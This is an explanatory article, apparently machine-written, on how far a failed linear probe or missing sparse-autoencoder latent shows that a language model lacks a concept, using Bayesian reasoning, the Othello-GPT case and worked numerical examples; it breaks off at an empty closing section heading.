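# Inferring that a concept is absent from a language model from failed probes or missing dictionary features

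## What does it mean to say that a language model has or lacks a concept?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given some text. It produces an enormous quantity of intermediate numbers along the way, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work is a search for concepts, in which they check whether anything inside the network differs reliably between, for example, French and English text, or true and false statements. They often use one of two tools. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "French", from the network's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks those numbers up into a long list of candidate parts, which a researcher can look through. A search that finds nothing gives a null result, which is ambiguous because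 the concept may be missing from the model or the tool may have missed it.

Suppose a researcher studies a language model trained only to predict text. She searches it for a concept of an assistant, roughly a helpful machine that answers a user's questions, and finds nothing. She then runs the same search on a version of the model further trained for conversation, and finds the concept. She concludes that the conversational training created it. She may be right, but she is inferring that the first model lacked the concept because her search didn't find it, and nobody can judge that inference without first settling what it means for a model to have a concept.

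### Base models and chat models

Developers make a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next word in a sequence, the standard method described in Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). This produces a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by continuing with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then train the same network further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds as an assistant. This second stage is called post-training, and it produces a chat model.

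Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a concept found in the chat model could be new, or the base model could have already had it and post-training changed how it is used. The stage at which a behaviour appears does not show which of these happened. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes researchers who ran probes on intermediate snapshots of a model in training. The probes could already distinguish concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining, well before any post-training would begin.

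### Layers, tokens and activations

Language models process text as tokens, chunks about the size of a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update (leaving out some rescaling) as

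new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the vector of one token by itself. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. A model with 26 layers that reads a 20-token sentence computes 520 of these. Researchers often search a single layer, and sometimes a single token position, so a null result is in the first place a fact about a small part of what the model computes.

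Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts and that need not have a name in any human language. A feature is a component of a model's activations that the model itself uses to represent something. The researcher starts with a concept and looks for a matching feature, but concepts and features may not correspond one to one.

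### Features as directions

Most searches rest on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version that most later work uses. In symbols, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Each feature has a fixed direction wᵢ, and xᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input. Reading a feature then takes only a dot product of h with the feature's direction.

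The linear representation hypothesis says that models represent features as directions, and how far it holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models lay out in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but almost no finding could refute it, because it allows for features that are not directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

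The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than their activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

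The five features are numbered in order around the pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the dot products are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. The nonzero values for the four inactive features are interference, which the network can filter out by ignoring anything up to 0.31. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their vectors add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. The dot products are then 0.62 for feature 2 and 0.19 each for features 1 and 3. Anyone who applies the same cut-off will wrongly report that feature 2 is present and that features 1 and 3 are absent.

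Real models have room for many more features than this. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the overlaps can be small, and they only matter when several overlapping features are active at once. Overlap can also help the network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. The networks placed related words so that they reinforced each other, with "December" helping to reconstruct "Christmas". Someone searching for a concept's direction may therefore find that it leans towards those of related concepts because the overlap is useful to the network.

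A concept can be absent, at least from networks simple enough to inspect completely. The toy network stored five features and dropped three. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which analyses the same kind of network, finds that even at the lowest achievable error some features may have a representation vector of length zero or close to it. A network with too little room for every concept can reach its lowest error by leaving one out, and a null result about that concept would be correct.

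### What a probe does

To build a probe, a researcher first collects texts and labels each one for the property of interest. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the example of a translation model and the question whether its input is English or French. She runs every text through the model and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. She then trains the probe on these saved vectors. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

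p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a direction that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. At first the probe guesses at random. Training nudges w and b after each error until the error stops falling. Finally she measures accuracy on texts that the probe did not see in training. The setup in *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the ingredients explicit: a representation, a property, a family of functions from which the probe comes, a training set and a test set. The result depends on all five.

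For the assistant case, the labels might mark whether the speaker in a passage is an AI assistant. If half the test passages belong to each class, a null result is an accuracy near 50%. In practice, accuracy often falls between 50% and 100%, and the researcher has to decide how high it must be to count as finding the concept.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE needs no labels. It learns to rebuild activations out of a few entries from a large dictionary, and the researcher looks afterwards to see what the entries are. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

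z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are constant vectors, all of which the SAE learns. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so that many entries of z can be exactly zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and together the columns are the dictionary. One entry, with its direction and its strength zᵢ, is a latent. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

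The first term penalises the reconstruction error h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a loss of this form and fixed the length of every dictionary direction at one. Without such a constraint, the SAE could lower the activity penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its directions to compensate. The paper trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer model. The larger dictionaries exceed the size of the layer because, if superposition holds, the layer contains more features than neurons.

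The researcher then interprets the latents, usually by reading the texts on which each one is most active. To look for an assistant concept, she can search these interpretations or test how well each latent, by itself, picks out the assistant passages in a labelled set. A null result means that no latent fits. Unlike a probe, which is trained to detect a chosen concept, the dictionary is trained only to reconstruct activations using few latents at a time. Its training can therefore succeed completely without producing a latent for a given concept.

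### What "has the concept" can mean

Saying that a model has concept C may mean that information about C is recoverable from the activations h, so that some decoder, however complicated, could compute from h whether C applies. This is a weak claim. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input fixes the activations, so they cannot hold information that the input lacked, and the interesting question is how the model organises and uses the information already there. For example, if a passage makes it clear that an assistant is speaking, and the activations preserve enough of the passage, a powerful enough decoder can extract that fact regardless of what the model does with it. Denying recoverability is a strong claim because it rules out every decoder, and a single failed probe is far from enough to establish it.

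A more demanding claim is that the model encodes C in a form simple enough for its later layers to read. Researchers usually take "simple" to mean linear because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a nonlinear code would take the model several. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger methods partly because a stronger method might recover structure that the model itself cannot access. Linear probes and SAEs both provide evidence about this claim, but they don't cover concepts that the model encodes nonlinearly.

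Even so, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim such as "this base model has no linear assistant concept" is testable only when it names the model, the layer, the exact definition of the concept, the data, and the tolerated error. Their best example is an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Someone who tried only the black-and-white probes could have wrongly reported that the same model had no linear representation of the board.

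The third claim is that C affects the output. Probing alone cannot establish this; one has to change the activations and watch what happens. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) contains a miniature case that shows why. A model must choose between class 0 and class 1, and its last internal state equals the right answer Z. It gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of Z − 2. Class 1 therefore scores −2 or −1 and always loses. The right answer sits in the state in the plainest possible form and never changes the choice. (It does change the probabilities. Under the usual conversion from scores, class 1 gets about 12% when Z is 0 and 27% when Z is 1, so even "affects the output" needs a definition.)

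Larger models show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that a model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them, which matters more for null results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), researchers swapped activations between runs of image models that count objects. Swapping the objects' activations in the middle layers changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but swapping did not change the answer. The researchers caution that influence on the answer does not by itself show that an activation carries the count, since it might transmit some intermediate signal.

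Philosophers disagree about whether having a concept requires an internal state that influences behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out informational theories, on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. On these theories, a successful probe is the right kind of evidence. Yetman finds them too permissive. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but a driver who navigates by it does nothing that concerns ink, so the map does not represent the ink. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they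 are necessary, so showing that a state fails one of them does not prove that it represents nothing.

Whether a model counts as having a concept can depend on the standard used. For example, a base model's activations might encode which speaker is an assistant even though its predictions never depend on that information. The model would have some concept of an assistant by the informational standard, but none by the causal standard, which requires the information to influence its predictions. A researcher studying where a chat model's behaviour comes from will probably want the causal standard, but then she needs to run an intervention as well as a probe.

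A further distinction, which applies to all of these, is between being able to represent a concept and having it active on a particular input. In the weighted sum above, the model can represent the concept if a direction wᵢ exists for it, and the concept is active on an input if its strength xᵢ is above zero. The term xᵢwᵢ contributes nothing if the model has no such direction, but also if the direction exists and nothing in the test texts activates it, so the activations look the same in both cases. For example, a base model could have an assistant feature that stays inactive while the model processes only cookery pages.

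Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a case in which the answer depends on where one looks. They studied whether the base model Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a token. One SAE for the model has a latent, number 6510, that behaves like a detector for "starts with S", with a score of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. This latent does not activate on the token "short", yet the model can spell the word, and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly. The information turned out to be carried by another latent, number 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings. Its direction has only about a fifth of latent 6510's alignment with the probe, but it is about five times as active on this token, so it supplies a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085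 to zero, the model's preference for the right letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. A researcher who checked only latent 6510 would have recorded a null result on "short", even though the activations linearly encoded the concept and the model was using it to answer.

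## How much should a failed search lower confidence that the concept is there?

Chanin and colleagues could check latent 6510 against a working probe, but a researcher who searches a base model for an assistant concept usually has no such check. She can use Bayes' theorem to combine her null result with her prior belief about whether the concept is there and a rough estimate of how reliable her method is.

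### The rule

Let p be the prior, the probability she gave to the concept's presence before she searched. The detection rate d is the probability that her method finds the concept if the model has it. The false-find rate f is the probability that her method reports the concept if the model lacks it. After a null result, the probability that the concept is present is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

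A null result can happen in only two ways. Either the concept is there and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the concept is absent and the search correctly reports nothing, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The formula gives the share of null results that are misses.

Suppose p = 0.7, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and imagine 1,000 searches. The concept is present in 700 of them, and the method misses it in 280. It is absent in the other 300, and the method reports nothing in 285. That makes 565 null results, of which 280 are misses, so a null result lowers the probability that the concept is present from 0.70 to about 0.50. With d = 0.95, there would be only 35 misses among 320 null results, and the probability would fall to 0.11. With d = 0.08, there would be 644 misses among 929 null results, and the probability would fall only to 0.69.

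A detection rate of 0.08 may look like a caricature, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features planted in realistic synthetic data. For other priors, with f still at 0.05, the probability after a null result is:

| Prior | d = 0.08 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
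| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The rule is shorter in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The ratio is below 1 whenever d exceeds f, so a null result is then some evidence of absence. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on d. At d = 0.6, a null result divides the odds that the concept is present by about 2.4, whereas a positive result would multiply them by d/f, which is 12. A method can therefore provide much stronger evidence of presence than of absence. Lowering confidence from 0.7 to below 0.05 with one null result would require a detection rate of about 0.98.

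### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Taken literally, the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" conflicts with the rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in 2009 using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The quantity (1 − d)/(1 − f) is such a ratio. It doesn't contain the prior, p, so researchers who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strongly a null result counts against the concept's presence.

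Sober's main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding one is evidence that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be evidence against it, though it may be very weak. Suppose that intermediates certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, that there is a 50% chance they existed if the species don't, and that palaeontologists would find a fossil of an intermediate that had existed 1% of the time. Finding one is then twice as probable on common ancestry as on separate ancestry (0.01 against 0.005), but failing to find one is almost equally probable on both (0.99 against 0.995). Strictly speaking, the slogan is wrong here, but following it would cause only a very small error.

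A failed search is no evidence either way when d equals f. Eddington (1939) gave the classic case in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*. A student of sea life casts a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. In the passage, reproduced by the University of St Andrews, an onlooker objects that the net cannot catch anything smaller, and the man replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish". For small creatures his net has d = 0 and f = 0, so the ratio is 1 and the catch should not change his opinion of whether they exist. Sober adapts the story to a choice between two hypotheses, that all the fish in a lake are long and that half of them are. A net that can hold only long fish will bring up only long fish under either hypothesis.

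An interpretability researcher may not notice that her search could not have found the concept. If she searches layer 5 for a feature that the model would only compute in layer 20, she will find nothing whether or not the model has it. And if she counts something as a concept only when her sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a latent for it, she rules out by definition any concept the SAE missed.

A more charitable reading of the slogan separates having reasons to believe something from having objective evidence for it. A researcher with only a hunch about d can reasonably lower her own confidence after a null result, but she has little that would persuade a colleague with a different hunch. On this reading, the slogan is a fair criticism of her evidence.

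Sober also points out that when we fail to observe one thing, we usually observe something else, and that we should use the more detailed description of what we observed. If a researcher decided beforehand that only an accuracy above 60% would count as finding the concept, then 50% and 58% are both null results. On a large test set, though, 58% might well be more probable if the model encodes the concept weakly than if it doesn't encode it at all. The researcher should therefore report the accuracy as well as whether it passed the threshold.

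### The detection rate of a whole search

The value of d depends on the texts and the sample size as well as on the tool. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, imagine an auditor who uses a linear probe to check a model for gender information. They score the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random passage from one class above a random passage from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. With the same model throughout, the probe scores 1.0 on sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she", 0.70 on a realistic corpus in which about seven sentences in ten mention no gender, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with sparser clues. The auditor cannot distinguish that last score from guessing.

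Hai and Li derive how large a share α of the texts must carry the signal before a probe can reach a given detection rate:

α ≈ 2.05 × (z₁₋f + z_d) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of texts and s is the distance between the two classes, in units of the spread within them. The z values come from the normal curve (1.64 for 0.95 and 0.25 for 0.6). With 400 texts, s = 1 and f = 0.05, about 19% of the texts must carry the signal for d to reach 0.6, and about 34% for d to reach 0.95. The formula assumes bell-shaped clusters, so it is only a guide, though Hai and Li report that it matched the detection boundary they measured on six openly available models. They recommend that an auditor who gets a null result below the threshold call it "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

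### Do two null results count twice?

If two searches with d = 0.6 miss independently, each null result lowers the odds, and the probability falls from 0.7 to about 0.29. But the two searches may miss exactly the same concepts, in which case the second null result adds nothing and the probability stays near 0.50.

Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 30% chance that neither search can detect this kind of concept, and that otherwise each search independently misses it one time in seven. Each search alone still has a detection rate of 0.6, but two null results now lower confidence only from 0.7 to 0.45.

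The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, had a blind spot of this sort. The aircraft's two recorders each had a beacon that should have sent an acoustic signal under water. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues later mapped where the wreck was likely to be by applying the rule above to 75,000 possible positions (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The team used a weighted average of the two, 0.77. The wreck turned out to lie in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and both beacons had apparently failed.

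Stone and colleagues already doubted the beacons, so they had also drawn a second map that ignored the silence, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. In hindsight, they thought it would have been better to estimate the wreck's position and the chance that the beacons had failed together. A researcher can likewise treat both the concept's presence and her SAE's detection rate as unknown. If her prior for the concept is 0.7 and she thinks the SAE is equally likely to have a detection rate of 0.08 or 0.95, a null result lowers the probability that the concept is present to 0.54 and raises the probability that she has the poor SAE from 0.5 to 0.74.

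Two SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same text, can miss a concept for the same reason, much as one crash can disable two beacons on the same aircraft. They learn from the same layer's activations and minimise the same loss, and often differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. If a concept rarely appears in the text, devoting a latent to it barely lowers the loss in either run.

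To measure how much the seed matters, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for the seed. For each latent in a given run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match. The average was about 75%. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few lay in the middle. If every latent had the same 75% chance of reappearing in each run, nearly all of them would have recurred in between 60 and 80 of the other dictionaries. Factors other than the seed therefore largely determine what a dictionary contains, which suggests that they also largely determine what it omits. This evidence about omissions is indirect, because the count excludes any feature that all 96 runs missed.

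Paulo and Belrose (2025) found less overlap between runs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents had clear meanings, so a second run can catch a concept that the first one missed. The disagreement with Gerasimov and colleagues may come partly from dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and partly from their stricter test for a match.

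Dictionaries with few latents in common may still miss the same concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text from one stream. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had strict matches for only 2% of the latents of one trained on 500 million. Yet the two scored about the same on how well their best single latent picked out a given concept. None of these studies measured how often a second dictionary misses a concept that the model has, given that the first one missed it, and the rule needs that rate. The partial overlap of latents therefore shows that a second run adds some evidence, but not how much.

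Switching to another kind of SAE may not help much either. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their synthetic features very unequal frequencies, as in real text, all four SAE designs captured almost exclusively the most frequent ones. All four could therefore miss a rare concept for the same reason. A labelled probe probably provides more independent evidence, because its training doesn't favour frequent concepts in the same way. But if it reads the same layer on the same texts and also looks for a single direction, it can still miss a concept for the same reason the SAEs do.

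### Where does the prior come from?

One source is how often the concept occurs in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) took 25 kinds of fact, such as which company has its headquarters where, and counted how often the two names in each fact occurred together in the training text. They then built one linear map for each kind of fact, from the activation for the subject ("France") to the activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They scored each map by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative.

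The scores rose with the counts, with a correlation of 0.82. They were consistently above 0.9 once the names had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached the count early or late in training. Good linear maps sometimes formed below these thresholds, so a low count does not establish absence. The thresholds are also for facts that link two names, so they don't directly apply to a concept such as "assistant", which has no fixed pair of words to count.

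Frequency probably affects d as well as p. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find. For a rare concept, a researcher might start from p = 0.3 and d = 0.08, and a null result would lower her confidence from 0.30 to 0.29. For a common concept, she might start from 0.95 for both, and a null result would lower her confidence from 0.95 to 0.50. Null results are therefore least informative about rare concepts, which are the ones most likely to be absent.

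The model's behaviour can also inform the prior, p. Merullo and colleagues found that the quality of the linear maps also tracked how accurately the model recalled the facts. If a base model continues a transcript differently depending on whether the assistant or the user is about to speak, something in its activations must carry that difference. This should raise p for some concept that separates the speakers, though the concept might only be "the polite one" or "whoever answers the questions". If the researcher has already included this behaviour in her prior, she can't count it again after the search as a separate reason to discount the null result.

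## What does a failed probe show?

The detection rate d in the rule above combines the effects of everything that can go wrong with a search. Even when a model represents a concept well, a probe can miss it because of the probe's labels, the layer and token it reads, the texts, the number of texts, or the kind of pattern it can learn. The best-documented case is the Othello model mentioned earlier, for which researchers could calculate exactly what the model should track.

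### The Othello case

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no boards or rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Whether a move is legal depends on where each player's discs are, so there was good reason to expect some record of the board in the activations.

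Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. They concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form". They then tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, and its error rate fell as low as 1.7%. When they edited the activations until this probe's output showed a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board.

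A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) again used linear probes on the same model, with the "mine" and "yours" labels described earlier. The error rate fell to 0.4% at the best layer. The table gives error rates in per cent. The first three rows are from Li and colleagues, and the last is from Nanda and colleagues.

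| Probe and labels | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's, so m × t is 1 for black discs and −1 for white ones. Suppose the activations contain m and t as two separate directions. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + k. The score is k + (a + b) or k − (a + b) for the two kinds of black disc, and k + (a − b) or k − (a − b) for the two kinds of white disc. The average is k for both colours, so no choice of a, b and k can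 put all the black discs on one side of a cut-off and all the white ones on the other. A nonlinear probe succeeds because it can learn to multiply m and t.

The original error rate fits this account. About 47% of the squares in the test positions held a disc. A probe that identified every empty square correctly and assigned each disc either colour with equal probability would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probes' error rate. The occupied squares can be read almost directly from the list of moves, which probably explains why even an untrained network did fairly well.

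So the first null result was correct for the labels that Li and colleagues chose, and Nanda and colleagues present their finding as an addition to it. Comparing against an untrained network was a sensible precaution, but it did not expose the problem with those labels. Separate probes for Black's turns and White's turns would have exposed it, because within each group "black" either always means "mine" or always means "yours".

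Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model used the directions they had found. They picked a disc and pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to change its owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding in a separately trained model, and even in a model with a single layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) presents the linear encoding as background.

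Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". A person looking at the board would describe the discs as black or white, but predicting a legal move for whoever is next depends on who owns each disc, not on its colour. The researchers also imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. That neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

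A probe for an assistant concept could fail in a similar way. Suppose a researcher labels passages by whether the speaker is an AI or a human, and balances them so that both ask and answer questions equally often. If the base model represents which speaker is answering but not which is artificial, her probe will score 50%. She will have missed the distinction between asking and answering, which many people would consider most of what an assistant is.

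### Looking in the wrong place

A probe of the right kind, trained on the right labels, can still fail at the wrong layer. Before the first layer of Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe got 63.4% of squares right. Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% without using the model, by guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. Six layers into the model, the nonlinear probe got 98.7%. Accuracy can also rise sharply within a single layer. A linear probe for whether a square was empty scored 76.8% on the activations entering the first layer and 98.9% after that layer's attention had brought in the earlier moves.

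No single layer suits every concept. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT, two older language models, for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit word such as "woman", the choice of layer hardly mattered. When only 30% of sentences did, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6 points of AUC (guessing scores 50 and a perfect probe 100) in all eight pairings of model and concept. In five of the eight, the best layer was the first or second. Hai and Li attribute this to the signal lying in individual words, which are easiest to read near the input. A concept that depends on following a conversation may well be easiest to read in a later layer, so it is sensible to scan them all.

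Each extra layer scanned is another chance to find something by luck. Hai and Li ran sets of 24 searches on pure noise, and in 83 to 95% of the sets, at least one search reported a find. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of searches reduced this to 3% or less. But it also makes each search more likely to miss a weak signal, which limits how much scanning more layers raises the detection rate.

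A probe can't succeed if it reads a token that comes before the relevant information. In models that predict the next word, the activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a passage reveals in its last sentence that the speaker is an assistant, a probe on the first sentence can't detect this. Many researchers average the activations over all the tokens of a text, which avoids this problem but dilutes the signal. If the feature is active on only one token of a twenty-token text and the noise is independent from token to token, averaging makes the separation between the two classes, relative to the noise, about 4.5 times smaller than it would be at the active token.

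A probe can also fail because the test texts don't require the concept. Near the end of an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate, and the model often computed its legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the full board. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. They leave open whether the model doesn't compute the full board because it doesn't need to, or relies on a cruder rule because it has difficulty computing the board. In either case, someone who tested only the last few moves would have underestimated what the model can represent. The same problem can arise in text about assistants. The word after "The capital of France is" is the same whoever is speaking, so the model can predict it without representing the speaker.

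The opposite problem is a comparison group that also activates the concept. Hai and Li built sentences about occupations that didn't mention gender, and scored them with a probe trained on sentences that did. The scores separated occupations held mostly by men from those held mostly by women, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87 depending on the model. Anyone who used such sentences as examples of "no gender" would be comparing strong gender information with weaker gender information. Advice columns and help-desk scripts could cause the same problem in a search for an assistant concept, since they contain helpful answers from people who are not AI assistants.

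### Too few texts, or too little signal in them

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation, so it may have several thousand. With only a few hundred texts, it can usually separate the training examples perfectly, whatever the labels mean, and then do poorly on new ones. This happened in Hai and Li's experiments when 30% of the texts carried the signal. AUC on the training texts stayed close to 1, and each doubling of the number of texts narrowed the gap between training and test AUC by only about 6%. With a stronger penalty on large weights, each doubling narrowed the gap by roughly 20%. Nanda and colleagues report that their Othello probes needed around 100,000 training examples to converge.

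More training does nothing about texts that lack the signal, and these set a ceiling on the score. Suppose that a share α of the texts carries the signal and that the model separates the two classes perfectly whenever it is there. Take a random pair of texts, one from each class. If either carries the signal, the probe ranks the pair correctly. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it can only guess. So

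highest possible AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

which is the limit of a more general formula that Hai and Li derive. At α = 0.3 this is 0.755, and their probes, trained on 300 texts each, scored between 0.67 and 0.73. At α = 0.05 it is 0.55. A model could have a flawless representation of the concept, and the probe would still look as if it were guessing.

Solving the detection threshold in the previous section for n gives the number of test texts a search needs. With f = 0.05, d = 0.95 and a separation of s = 1, that number is about 500 if 30% of the texts carry the signal and about 4,500 if 10% do. These figures are optimistic because the formula describes the best possible probe. On synthetic data, where Hai and Li knew the true separation, their trained probes needed the signal in 2 to 2.5 times as many texts as predicted. Since n depends on the square of α, compensating for that takes four to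 six times as many texts. The separation also fell by about half when Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their template sentences into more natural prose, and halving s quadruples n.

A probe can also score low because the inputs leave the answer uncertain. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to pool the results of several studies of one effect. To weight the studies well, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which it isn't given. Garg probed for the total weight and scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the target that it explains. On a new kind of data, where noise within each study mattered more, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the model's predictions became much worse, as though the representation had broken down.

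Garg then worked out the best score that anyone could have reached from the complete input. This ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg's floor is the score available from the simplest part of the input, here the stated noise of each study, and it had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available room that the probe recovered is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

and it went from 78% to 82%. The representation was about as good as before, and the data had less to offer. If the ceiling is close to the floor, a null result says nothing about the model. For passages about assistants, a researcher could get a rough idea of the ceiling by asking people to label them. If they can't tell who is speaking, she has little reason to expect it of a probe.

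### When a more flexible probe helps

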